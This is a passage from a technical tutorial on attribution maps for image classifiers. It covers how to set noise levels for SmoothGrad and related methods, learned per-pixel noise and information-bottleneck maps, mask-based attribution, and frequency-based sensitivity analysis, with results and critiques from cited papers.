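For this unit, stronger noise is always better, because the average points along w at every σ. The same is true of any single filter followed by a threshold, but not of deeper units. Suppose a unit's response is x₁ + 10·max(0, x₂ − 5), and pixel values in real images lie between 0 and 1. The second pixel then doesn't affect the response to any real image. Starting from a blank image, the average gradient is about (1, 0.06) at σ = 2 and (1, 1.6) at σ = 5, so strong enough noise makes the irrelevant pixel look more important than the first.

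Units also differ in how much noise they need. The invented edge filter on the upper edge of the 7's bar has a sum of −10, and activating it in 8% of samples would take σ ≈ 1.6, which is more than the pixel range. Any picture made at that noise level therefore describes inputs very far from digits.

Training the network on noisy images can raise the upper limit on noise, because such images are then closer to what it was trained on. Smilkov and colleagues found that this training also reduced the specks in gradient maps, and that combining it with SmoothGrad gave the cleanest maps. But it produces a different network, so it doesn't help people understand an existing one.

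### Finding a level from an accuracy curve

Borji and Lin varied the noise level in an experiment with two networks, one trained to tell 1s from 7s and the other to tell 5s from 6s. They showed each network mixtures γ·digit + (1 − γ)·noise, using about ten million trials. They then made classification images from the noise patterns and the networks' answers, in the same way as Ahumada.

The resulting pictures highlighted regions that favour one digit over the other. The pattern faded as the noise increased, but with pure noise (γ = 0) it still resembled the pattern at γ = 0.3. This is reassuring, but both settings are noisy. At γ = 0.3 the digit has only 30% of its original intensity, and the noise has more than twice its weight. Lowering γ also dims the digit as it adds noise, so the test doesn't separate the two effects. Adding noise to an undimmed digit would.

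The S-shaped curve of accuracy against γ suggests that the useful noise levels are on the slope between its two flat parts. On the top flat part, noise hardly ever changes the answer, so the answers contain almost no information about which noise patterns matter. The digit itself hardly affects the answer on the bottom flat part.

Suppose we add Gaussian noise to one image and record only the labels that a two-class linear classifier gives the noisy copies. A classification image needs the fewest trials when half the copies keep the original label. For the same relative error, we need about 1.5 times as many trials if 84% keep it, about five times as many if 98% do, and about 56 times as many if 99.9% do. We can therefore use noise that leaves most labels unchanged without needing many more trials, and the weaker noise keeps the inputs closer to real images.

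The curve should be for the image or class under study, because the MNIST network's bias towards 8 would distort an average over all ten digits.

Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, turned an accuracy curve into an explicit rule, although their noise goes on the network's weights and not on its input. They multiply each weight by a random number near 1, average the gradient maps of many such altered networks, and choose the noise level from the relative drop in accuracy:

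relative drop = 1 − (accuracy with noise − chance accuracy) / (clean accuracy − chance accuracy)

The recommended noise level lowers the network's accuracy by about 5%. For a ten-class network with 99.2% accuracy on clean inputs, this means raising the noise until accuracy falls to 94.7%.

The formula works equally well for input noise, but a 5% drop in accuracy may be too cautious for SmoothGrad. Bykov and colleagues found that the noise usually recommended for SmoothGrad lowers accuracy significantly. They suspect that this is part of why the method works, because the noisy copies reach the boundary between classes, where the score changes fastest.

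### The usual 10 to 20%

Smilkov and colleagues expressed the noise level as a share of the pixel range, σ/(x_max − x_min). They compared maps of five gazelle photographs at several noise levels, with 50 noisy copies each, and judged that 10 to 20% best balanced the sharpness of the map against keeping the structure of the photograph. They made a similar comparison on five MNIST digits with 100 copies. They note that the best level varied from image to image.

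They also saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. This is expected from averaging, since going from 50 to 100 copies only reduces the random error from 14% to 10% of the scatter between single maps.

These settings are still in use. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) used 10% of the normalised pixel range and 50 copies to clean up maps showing which parts of a training image influenced a later prediction. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) used σ = 0.1 and 20 copies as one of several checks on maps from game-playing networks. Its description of SmoothGrad doesn't give the pixel range for this σ. A σ of 0.1 would be 10% of the range for pixels between 0 and 1, but only 0.04% for pixels between 0 and 255, where the map would be almost the same as the plain gradient.

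A noise level given as a percentage can be ambiguous if the range it refers to isn't stated. In a foggy photograph with values between 0.4 and 0.6, 10% of the image's own range is 0.02, while 10% of the range of all photographs is 0.1.

### Setting the level automatically

A fixed noise level pushes many pixel values out of the valid range. When Zhou, Wang and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 20% noise and 50 noisy copies of each, 12.62% of the noisy pixel values were darker than black or brighter than white (*Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, 2024). They argue that the network's gradients at such values are meaningless and leave specks in the map that more copies can't remove.

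Their method, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level, based on how close its value is to the limits:

σ_i = min(x_i − x_min, x_max − x_i) / (√2·erfinv((1 + c)/2))

Here x_i is the pixel's value, erfinv is the inverse of the error function, and c is a confidence level, which Zhou and colleagues set to 0.95. The method has three steps:

1. For each pixel, find the distance to the nearer limit.
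2. Divide it by the denominator, which is about 2.24 for c = 0.95, to get that pixel's σ.
3. Add Gaussian noise with these levels to the image and average the gradients over many copies, as in SmoothGrad.

If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel gets σ = 0.22, a pixel at 0.8 gets 0.09 and a pixel at 0.98 gets 0.009. At most 2.5% of the noisy values for any pixel fall outside the range. This limit is stricter than c = 0.95 suggests, because the formula uses (1 + c)/2 where an ordinary 95% interval would use c. For pixel values spread evenly over the range, Zhou and colleagues calculate that an average of 1.4% of noisy values fall outside it, compared with 16% for SmoothGrad.

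Zhou and colleagues found AdaptGrad's maps clearer and more detailed than SmoothGrad's. The maps were also more concentrated, scoring 0.561 for sparseness on VGG-16, against 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.542 for the plain gradient. A concentrated map isn't necessarily correct, and the researchers acknowledge that such measures are only indirect evidence.

The comparison also changes both the average amount of noise and whether the noise adapts to each pixel. If pixel values are evenly spread, AdaptGrad's average σ is about 11% of the range, roughly half of SmoothGrad's 20%. Comparing AdaptGrad with SmoothGrad at 11% would show how much of the improvement comes from adapting the noise to each pixel.

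AdaptGrad is a poor fit for MNIST because it adds no noise to pixels at exactly 0 or 1, and most of a digit image is blank background at 0. It can still compute a gradient at those pixels, but it averages only over changes to the grey pixels. With this noise, the version of SmoothGrad that uses class scores instead of gradients would fail at the blank pixels, because it needs noise on a pixel to measure that pixel's effect. AdaptGrad sets σ from the pixel's value alone, unlike methods that learn each pixel's noise level from the network's response.

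Keeping pixel values within the valid range doesn't make an image realistic either. Television static, for example, has only valid pixel values but doesn't look like a photograph.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) starts instead from the problem that maps made at different noise levels can contradict each other. The class score can be pictured as rising and falling in waves as one pixel gets brighter. Short waves have steep slopes, so they dominate the plain gradient, but noise averages out waves that are short compared with σ. Together, the two effects make SmoothGrad most sensitive to waves about 6σ long, which is about 0.06 in pixel value at σ = 0.01 and 0.6 at σ = 0.1. If one pixel produces mainly short waves and another mainly long ones, either can look more important, depending on σ.

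For SmoothGrad-Squared, Mehrpanah and colleagues propose choosing the noise level that extracts the most information about the classifier. With Gaussian noise, this means making a map at each of many levels, summing the values in each map, multiplying each sum by σ^(5/2), and choosing the level with the largest result. One can choose a level for a whole dataset, one image or one pixel. They report that choosing the level this way makes the maps more consistent and can improve their scores in tests that remove pixels.

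However, the derivation assumes that noise suppresses short waves in the average of squared gradients, which isn't generally true. In the earlier zigzag example, the slope alternates between 5 and −3. Noise that covers many teeth brings the average slope to 1, but the average squared slope stays at 17 however strong the noise is. The rule would then choose the largest σ tried. It is safer to treat the rule as a heuristic and trust its choice only if the maximum lies strictly inside the tested range.

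### Normalisation, clipping and colour

Most programs rescale an image before passing it to the network. For ImageNet networks, the usual method is to start with colour values between 0 and 1, subtract an average for each colour, and divide by 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. If we add noise with σ = 0.1 after this step, its standard deviation is only about 2.3% of the original range. To get 10%, we need σ ≈ 0.44.

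Zhou and colleagues give the range after normalisation as −2.12 to 2.64. With these constants, the lower limit is the red value for black and the upper limit is the blue value for full brightness, so no single colour channel covers the whole range. The difference is small, since 20% of the combined range is 21 to 22% of each channel's own range.

In some datasets, noise with the same σ after normalisation can differ greatly between colours in the original units. Suppose the red values vary a lot and the program divides them by 0.25, while the blue values hardly vary and it divides them by 0.05. Noise with σ = 0.5 after normalisation then has σ = 0.125 in the original red values and 0.025 in the original blue ones. This may be reasonable, because it keeps the noise in proportion to each colour's normal variation. But when we multiply the noise by the responses and average the results, each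 colour's part of the average is proportional to its own σ² in the original units. With equal gradients, red would look 25 times as important as blue, so we should divide each part by its own σ² before comparing them.

Clipping replaces every value below the valid range with the minimum and every value above it with the maximum. This keeps the inputs valid but changes the noise. On a blank pixel, clipping turns negative noise into zeros, so the pixel gets brighter by 0.4σ on average and its standard deviation drops to 0.58σ. With σ = 0.2, the blank background of a digit turns into a speckled grey with an average of 0.08.

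Clipping can also create a false outline. Suppose the class score is linear and depends equally on every pixel. We clip the noisy images but multiply the responses by the original, unclipped noise. A pixel at 0 or 1 now affects the score in only about half the samples, because in the other half clipping returns it to its original value. Its estimated gradient is therefore half the true one, while a mid-grey pixel with weak noise keeps nearly all of its gradient. In MNIST, most grey pixels lie along the edges of strokes, so the map would show the outline of the digit even though this classifier treats all pixels alike. Software that computes gradients through the clipping step has the same problem. For SmoothGrad, we can avoid it by clipping first and then taking the gradient with respect to the clipped image.

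### Sweeping the noise level

Since no rule works for every unit and image, the safest approach is to try a range of levels. For a unit in a small network with pixel values between 0 and 1, the procedure could be:

1. Write down the pixel range, whether the noise goes in before or after normalisation, and whether the program clips the result.
2. Choose levels that cover the plausible range in roughly equal ratios, such as σ = 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Use the same noise patterns at every level, multiplied by σ, so that differences between the pictures don't come from different random draws.
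3. At each level, count how often the unit responds. For a class score, record how often the network keeps its original answer. A level that produces only a handful of responses needs more samples or should be left out.
4. Split the samples at each level into two halves, make a picture from each, and correlate the two pictures pixel by pixel. If the full average has a random error of 10%, the correlation should be about 0.98. A much lower value means that there are too few samples.
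5. Compare the pictures from neighbouring levels. If the halves agree with each other but the levels don't, more samples won't help, because the network's average behaviour really does change with the noise.
6. If the picture is stable over several levels, use the weakest of them that gives enough responses, since its inputs are closest to the starting image. If it is never stable, show several pictures instead of choosing one.
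7. Report the whole sweep, with the response rate and number of samples at each level. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that people are tempted to look for settings that make a map match what they already expect, and a reader who sees only the final picture can't tell whether this happened.

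## How much noise can each pixel take before the response changes?

We map how much noise we can add to each pixel by limiting how much the response may change and looking for the largest noise level σ_i at each pixel i within that limit. The more the response depends on a pixel's exact value, the lower this level is.

### The linear case

Suppose the response is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and we add independent Gaussian noise to each pixel. The variance of the response is then the sum of all the w_i²σ_i². We want this variance to be small and the noise to be large, so we minimise

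Σ w_i²σ_i² − λ Σ ln σ_i

The second sum rewards noise, and λ sets the size of the reward. The logarithm comes from information theory, where the entropy of a Gaussian (a measure of how uncertain its value is) equals ln σ plus a constant.

Each σ_i appears in one term of each sum, so we can solve for each pixel separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2w_i²σ_i − λ/σ_i = 0, and so the inverse relation between tolerance and weight seen earlier:

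σ_i = √(λ/2) / |w_i|

With λ = 0.02, pixels with weights 2, 1 and 0.5 tolerate noise levels of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, a ratio of 1:2:4. This ratio depends on the logarithm in the reward. If we rewarded the sum of the σ_i instead, the ratio would be 1:4:16, with the pixels in the same order.

A pixel with zero weight can take any amount of noise without affecting the response, so its σ_i would grow without limit. We therefore need a cap, such as the pixel range.

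For a linear response, λ only sets the overall scale, and making it four times as large doubles every noise level. In a network with ReLUs it can also change which pixel looks more important. Take the response x₁ + max(0, 3x₂ − 0.6) on a blank image:

| λ | Noise tolerated by pixel 1 | Noise tolerated by pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

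As before, stronger noise switches the ReLU on more often, and here the ReLU's steep slope eventually makes the second pixel the more sensitive one. Learning the noise levels therefore means choosing λ instead of one σ for the whole image.

### Learning the noise levels of a network

A network has no such formula, so we have to learn the σ_i by gradient descent. Guan, Wang and colleagues did this for text in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP* (2019). They gave each word one noise level and added the noise to the list of numbers that represents the word. In their example, "It is very funny!", the word "funny" should tolerate little noise and "It" a lot.

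Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks*, extended the method to pixels. Their response is the output of a whole layer, h(x), and they minimise

(average of |h(x + noise) − h(x)|²) / D − λ Σ ln σ_i

where D is the average squared change that weak noise, equally strong at every pixel, causes in the same layer. The procedure repeats four steps:

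1. Draw a standard Gaussian value for every pixel and multiply it by that pixel's σ_i.
2. Add the result to the image and run the network up to the chosen layer.
3. Measure how far the layer's output has moved from its output on the clean image.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every σ_i, and adjust them.

Ma and colleagues tune λ until the average squared change is about 1.5D, with D measured at a noise variance of 0.01 (σ = 0.1). For the three weights above, this would give noise levels of 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32.

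Dividing by D makes different layers comparable. To test this, Ma and colleagues divided one layer's weights by 4 and multiplied the next layer's by 4, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. This rescaling changed the size of the values in gradient-based maps but not the size of Ma and colleagues' measures.

One measure of how much of the image a layer discards is the sum of the pixels' entropies, each equal to ln σ_i plus a constant. A second measure, reconstruction uncertainty, is how much the pixels vary under the noise when another network rebuilds the image from the layer's output. The two measures can disagree. If a layer only adds up all the pixels, every pixel affects it, but nobody could recover any single pixel from the total. Conversely, a layer may ignore a pixel whose value is easy to guess from its neighbours.

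Ma and colleagues test whether a network discards more information about the background than about the object by subtracting the average entropy of the pixels inside the object from the average outside it. A difference of ln 2 (about 0.69) means that background pixels typically tolerate twice as much noise. In *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding*, a later version of the paper, networks with higher accuracy usually had a larger difference. This measure assumes that the background is irrelevant, so it would give a low score to a network that recognises trains by their tracks, even if the map were correct.

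Ma and colleagues also used their measures to compare ways of training and altering networks. Compressing a VGG-16 trained on bird photographs reduced the information it discarded, and so did training a smaller network to imitate a larger one. They suggest that such networks may be more sensitive to noise. This follows almost directly from the definition, since a network that discards less information tolerates less noise. *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (2022) used the same pixel entropies as a starting point for counting the "knowledge points" in a network.

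When the noise is weak, the network is nearly linear. The squared change in the response is then a sum over pixels, where each pixel contributes σ_i² times the sum of the squared slopes of all the layer's units at that pixel. The best σ_i is therefore inversely proportional to the Euclidean norm of those slopes, which we can compute without any learning. A learned map adds information only where it differs from this inverse gradient map, so it is worth making both.

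The method also treats the noise at different pixels as independent. Suppose a unit responds to the sum of two pixels. Brightening one and darkening the other by the same amount doesn't change the unit's response, but the map can't show this because it has only one number for each pixel.

### Counting the remaining information in bits

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, add the noise inside the network instead of to the image. Their method, information bottleneck attribution (IBA), replaces each value R in an intermediate layer with a mixture:

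Z = m·R + (1 − m)·ε

Here m is between 0 and 1, and ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation as R across many images. The value passes unchanged at m = 1 and is replaced entirely by noise at m = 0. This limits the noise to the value's normal variation, so it can't grow without bound when the value is unimportant.

If R lies z standard deviations from its mean, the information that gets through is

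[−ln(1 − m) + ((1 − m)² + m²z²)/2 − 1/2] / ln 2 bits

At m = 0 this is zero. At m = 0.5 it is 0.64 bits for a value one standard deviation from the mean and 1.18 bits for a value two standard deviations away, because an unusual value is easier to distinguish from the noise.

To make a map for one image:

1. Start with m ≈ 0.993 everywhere, so that almost everything passes.
2. Make ten copies of the image and add different noise to each at the chosen layer.
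3. Compute the loss, which is the classification error plus β times the total information.
4. Adjust all the m values to reduce the loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, which takes 100 runs of the network in total.
6. Add up the bits over all channels at each position and enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image.

The constant β still has to be chosen globally. Schulz and colleagues got their best results with β at about 10/k, where k is the number of values in the layer. When β was 1000/k or more, the noise removed all the information, the map was blank and the probability of the correct class fell to 0.

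The formula for the bit counts treats the layer's values as independent and Gaussian. When they are not, it overestimates the information, so Schulz and colleagues can guarantee that an area with zero bits is not necessary for the answer. The network may still use that area when there is no noise. If a photograph shows two dogs, for example, either may be enough for the answer, and the map may leave one out. The guarantee applies to positions in the intermediate layer rather than to pixels. The receptive fields of these positions overlap, so a pixel under a position with zero bits can still affect the answer through a neighbouring position.

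Schulz and colleagues tested the maps on two ImageNet networks. For the first test, they used 11,849 photographs with a box drawn around the object. If the box contained n pixels, they measured what share of the n highest-ranked pixels fell inside it. For the second, they replaced 8×8 tiles of each photograph with a constant value, once starting with the most important tiles and once with the least important. The score is the area between the two resulting curves of class probability, and higher is better.

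| Method | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 | Tiles, ResNet-50 | Tiles, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.439 | 0.399 | 0.485 | 0.438 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.468 | 0.419 | 0.565 | 0.555 |
| IBA, β = 10/k | 0.620 | 0.593 | 0.572 | 0.582 |

Guided Grad-CAM combines guided backpropagation with a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. IBA scored much higher than Guided Grad-CAM in the box test but only slightly higher in the tile test, and slightly lower with 14×14 tiles on ResNet-50. IBA's small leads in the tile test are weak evidence that it is better, because Schulz and colleagues tuned IBA's settings on that test but used the recommended settings for the other methods.

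### Moving the bottleneck to the pixels

IBA maps are blurry because the bottleneck is at an intermediate layer, which has a coarser grid than the image. Using an earlier layer would make them sharper, but the independence assumption is less accurate closer to the input, so the method overestimates the information and removes too much. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* shows this with a photograph of a broom. As the bottleneck moves towards the first layer of VGG-16, the broom fades from the map.

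The paper's method, InputIBA, works around this in three stages. It first runs IBA at a deep layer, where the assumption is reasonable. Next, it searches for a noisy version of the image that produces the same distribution of values at that layer. A second network learns to tell the two distributions apart, and the search continues until they are hard to distinguish. Finally, InputIBA uses this noisy image to better estimate the information in each pixel, and optimises a new bottleneck directly on the pixels.

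The researchers scored how well the maps matched boxes around the objects in 1,000 photographs, using a measure that also penalises importance outside the box. InputIBA scored 0.476 and IBA 0.356. Guided backpropagation, which did badly when researchers randomised the weights, came joint second with 0.421, so a good score doesn't show that a map explains the network.

The tests that hide or reveal pixels are more relevant. InputIBA did best on ImageNet when the researchers inserted or deleted pixels in order of importance. Its maps also best predicted how the output changed when they hid random sets of more than about 100 pixels. But the method is slow, taking 24 seconds to produce one 224×224 map on a single graphics card.

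### Keeping a response with a soft mask

A recent relative replaces pixels with other image content instead of noise. SEAMS, which Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, introduced, looks for a small set of pixels that is enough to preserve a chosen response. This can be a class probability or the network's internal description of the image. The mask M gives each pixel a value between 0 (replaced) and 1 (kept):

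M = α·u / (average of u), limited to the range from 0 to 1

Each pixel has a positive value u, and α is a budget for the whole mask. Raising one pixel's u lowers every other pixel's share, so most mask values end up close to 0 or 1. SEAMS learns both u and α by minimising the squared change in the response plus 2α. The factor of 2 plays the same role as λ and β.

Where the mask is 0, SEAMS fills the image with a blend of a blurred copy and a strongly distorted copy of the photograph. The blurred copy keeps the rough layout, while the distorted copy makes it harder for leftover colours and textures to preserve the response.

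Trędowicz and colleagues compared SEAMS with other methods by keeping only the 10% of pixels that each ranked highest and filling in the rest with plausible values. The average probability of the target class was 74.2% with SEAMS, 56.4% with the next best method and 14.3% with SmoothGrad. The test favours SEAMS because it is designed to find pixels that are sufficient for the network's response, while SmoothGrad measures sensitivity to small changes. The network was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, so the result may not apply to convolutional networks.

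The SEAMS experiments on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, did not include the competing methods. Revealing pixels on a grey background in the order of the mask gave an average class probability of 0.775, and covering them in that order gave 0.258. Masks from different random starts had a correlation of 0.84, compared with only 0.27 between masks for ConvNeXt-Tiny and those for a small vision transformer, so the two networks seem to need different pixels. Even for ConvNeXt-Tiny alone, two masks shared only about 60% of the area they covered together, so the sufficient set of pixels is not unique.

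### Can the optimiser exploit quirks of the network?

A mask for a 224×224 image has 50,176 adjustable values, so an optimiser might preserve the response through an accidental pattern that has little to do with what the network normally uses. All the methods in this section carry this risk, and they have several safeguards against it.

Drawing fresh noise at each step prevents the same noise values from cancelling every time. Suppose a response has weights 2 and 1, and we always use the noise values 0.5 and −1, multiplied by the noise levels σ₁ and σ₂. The response changes by σ₁ − σ₂, which is zero whenever the two levels are equal. The optimiser could then make both levels enormous, and neither pixel would appear to matter. SEAMS similarly draws four new distorted copies at each step. It also randomly crops, rotates and recolours the combined image so that the mask doesn't depend on an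 exact arrangement of pixels.

Another is **smoothness**. Schulz and colleagues found that without it, their masks developed a grid pattern, because pooling and convolutions that skip positions ignore parts of their input. So they blur the mask during optimisation, which also keeps it from concentrating on tiny areas. But the grid may have been partly accurate, since the network does ignore some positions. Smoothing can also hide an object's shape, as the InputIBA researchers observed in maps made with Fong and colleagues' smooth masks.

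Neither safeguard prevents a subtler problem with IBA. Its loss favours a high probability for the target class over the original probability, and after optimisation the probability is usually close to 1. If the network assigned the class a probability of only 60% for the original photograph, the noise has removed evidence against the class, and the map partly explains a prediction more confident than the original. The losses of Ma and colleagues and of SEAMS avoid this by penalising changes in either direction.

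IBA and InputIBA maps both change when the weights do, but as with other maps, this doesn't settle the objection. A better test is to freeze the finished map and disturb the unimportant pixels in a way that wasn't used during optimisation. The 10% test in SEAMS comes close, because it filled in the missing pixels by a different method from the one used to learn the mask. The class probability stayed high, which suggests that the masks don't depend only on quirks of the blurred and distorted filling, at least for that transformer.

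## Which spatial frequencies does a network respond to?

Noise also has a scale. Fine speckle and a slow drift from dark to light can have the same standard deviation, yet a network may work well with one and fail with the other. We can find out which scales affect the network by adding noise that contains only coarse patterns or only fine ones.

Blurring the handwritten 7 gives a grey 7 without sharp edges, which is the coarse part of the image. Subtracting the blurred image from the original leaves the fine part, a set of thin light and dark lines along the edges of the strokes.

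The Fourier transform splits an image into waves that add up to the original. Each wave is a pattern of regular stripes with a direction, a strength, a phase (where the bright stripes fall) and a spatial frequency, which is usually measured as the number of bright stripes across the image. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, a wave of 28 cycles per image has bright stripes eight pixels apart.

White noise contains every wave at the same average strength, but there are many more fine waves than coarse ones. About 80% of its power is in waves shorter than four pixels, and only about 1% is in waves longer than 16. White noise therefore mostly tests how a network responds to fine detail.

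### The frequency response of one filter

Slide the filter (1, 0, −1) along a row of pixels that contains the wave cos(ωt), where t is the pixel's position and ω is the angle by which the wave advances per pixel. The output at position t is

cos(ω(t − 1)) − cos(ω(t + 1)) = 2 sin(ω)·sin(ωt)

This is another wave of the same frequency, with an amplitude of 2|sin ω|.

| Length of the wave | ω | Amplitude of the output |
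|---|---|---|
| Uniform brightness | 0 | 0 |
| 28 pixels | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 8 pixels | 0.79 | 1.41 |
| 4 pixels | 1.57 | 2 |
| 3 pixels | 2.09 | 1.73 |
| 2 pixels | 3.14 | 0 |

The filter subtracts one pixel from another two steps away. The two pixels are equal, and so cancel, both in a uniform area and in the finest possible pattern, where light and dark alternate from one pixel to the next. The response is largest for a wave four pixels long, because one pixel can then be on a bright stripe while the other is on a dark one.

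A noise picture of this filter would show a light pixel and a dark pixel with a gap between them. Few people would guess from this picture that the filter does not respond to the finest alternation of light and dark. A whole network has no such simple formula, so we have to measure its response one wave at a time.

### Fourier heat maps

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, make these measurements as follows:

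1. Choose a frequency and direction, and make the matching wave U, scaled so that the squares of its pixel values add up to 1.
2. Multiply U by a fixed number v and randomly by +1 or −1. Add the result to a test image, separately for each colour.
3. Run the network and record whether its answer is wrong.
4. Repeat this for many images and plot the error rate at the point that stands for this wave.
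5. Move on to the next wave.

The centre of the map stands for the coarsest waves and the edges for the finest. Opposite points stand for the same wave, so a map for 32×32 images needs 514 waves. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used 1,000 images and v = 4, which typically changes a pixel by 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The same procedure works for a layer inside the network if, instead of the error, one records the distance between the layer's outputs for the clean and the disturbed image. For the filter (1, 0, −1) before its ReLU, this distance is v·2|sin ω| for every image, apart from effects at the borders. In deeper layers it depends on the image, so Yin and colleagues average it over many images.

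Every wave has the same energy, but photographs contain far more coarse structure than fine. A coarse wave is therefore small compared with what the image already contains at that frequency, while a fine wave can be much stronger than the image's own fine detail. This probably makes networks look more robust at the centre of the map.

### Ordinary, noise-trained and adversarially trained networks

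Yin and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. The first was trained normally, the second was trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and the third was trained adversarially, on images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes.

The ordinary network made many errors for all but the coarsest waves. The other two made far fewer errors for fine waves but slightly more for the coarsest ones. As a check, Yin and colleagues replaced the single waves with random noise restricted to a range of frequencies. The ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the other two for the coarsest noise, but far higher for fine noise. Noise training had the same effect on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

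These maps help explain a pattern in how the networks handle damaged images. Shot noise adds fine grain, while fog and reduced contrast mainly change the coarse part of the image. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five levels of severity for the damaged images.

| Test images | Ordinary | Noise-trained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.26% | 93.69% | 87.25% |
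| Shot noise | 67.73% | 92.33% | 82.75% |
| Fog | 89.97% | 71.94% | 72.63% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.25% | 57.03% | 77.00% |

Both kinds of training improve accuracy on grainy images but reduce it on foggy ones. The adversarially trained network's lower accuracy at reduced contrast is weaker evidence, because this network is also nine points less accurate on clean images.

The gradient of a network's output with respect to its input gives a quicker way to measure sensitivity to very weak waves. The slope of the output in the direction of a wave is the dot product of the gradient and the wave, so the Fourier transform of one gradient gives the slopes for all waves at once. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, base their measure on this transform. They found that networks are consistently sensitive to particular frequencies,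 which depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

*Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) uses heat maps to compare ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 before and after pruning, which removes many of the weights. It calculates the percentage increase in error at each frequency and averages these increases over the map. Coarse waves have little effect on this average, because fewer than 5% of the points on a 32×32 map represent waves of four cycles per image or less. Using percentage increases also emphasises frequencies where the unpruned network made few errors. A rise from 5% to 10% error counts as a 100% increase, while a rise from 50% to 55% counts as 10%.

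### Critical-band masking

Critical-band masking comes from research on hearing, and vision researchers later used it to study how people recognise letters. The experimenter adds noise limited to one frequency band and finds the bands where it harms recognition most. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, gave the same test to 14 people and 76 trained networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They call the critical band a "channel", which is unrelated to the channels of a convolutional network.

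The task was to sort 1,100 ImageNet photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. Subramanian and colleagues made the photographs grey and reduced their contrast to 20%, so that strong noise wouldn't push pixel values out of range. They added noise in seven frequency bands, centred on frequencies from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. Each band was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. They tested four noise levels, from σ = 0.02 to σ = 0.16, and a condition without noise.

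For each band, they found the noise level at which accuracy fell to 50%. They then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven results and took its width at half its height as the bandwidth. People had a bandwidth of 1.00 octave, and noise harmed them most at about 28 to 56 cycles per image, where waves are four to eight pixels long. Every network had a larger bandwidth, from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 octaves for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's bandwidth covers a 63-fold range of frequencies, so it was vulnerable to both coarse and fine noise that hardly affected people.

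The figures are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Each network was tested on only about 30 photographs per condition, so an accuracy near 50% has a random error of about nine percentage points. The fit also depends on a few widely spaced noise levels.

The estimate of the human band depends heavily on the curve fitted to people's answers. *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* (Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same answers with a different model and a different definition of width. It found a band 1.5 octaves wide, centred at roughly 14 to 19 cycles per image, about an octave lower than the earlier estimate. The human band is still narrower than that of any tested network, but its exact position is uncertain.

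### Does adversarial training widen the band?

In the 2023 experiment, Subramanian and colleagues also compared ResNet-50 networks that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training. Stronger training widened the band, which they interpreted as vulnerability to noise at more frequencies. This seems to conflict with Yin and colleagues' heat maps, where adversarial training removed most of the sensitivity to fine waves.

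The low contrast of the photographs may explain the difference. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, point out that adversarially trained networks do badly on low-contrast images even without noise. Suppose noise in some band reduces the accuracy of two networks by a fifth. A network that starts at 95% falls to 76%, well above the 50% threshold, while one that starts at 60% falls to 48%, so the band counts as critical only for the second network.

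Gavrikov and Keuper therefore divided each accuracy by the accuracy without noise. They also used all 50,000 validation photographs and all 1,000 ImageNet categories, and tested 48 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. The adversarially trained networks now had the narrowest bands, and networks with narrower bands tended to be more robust to adversarial attacks. (One summary sentence in the paper reverses this relationship, which doesn't fit the reported correlations.) The band's position was unrelated to any of their performance measures.

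This correction brings the masking results closer to those from the heat maps, but the result is fragile. When Gavrikov and Keuper kept the original photographs and 16 categories and corrected only for contrast, they found no relation between bandwidth and performance across all the networks. It is therefore doubtful that adversarial training widens the band, and the claim that it narrows the band needs another test.

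### Would a human-like band make networks more robust?

In the 2023 experiment, the band's width, position and noise sensitivity together accounted for 51% of the variation in shape bias, a network's tendency to classify an object by its shape when shape and texture conflict. They also accounted for 66% of the variation in robustness among the adversarially trained networks. Subramanian and colleagues suggested that narrowing a network's band might make it more robust.

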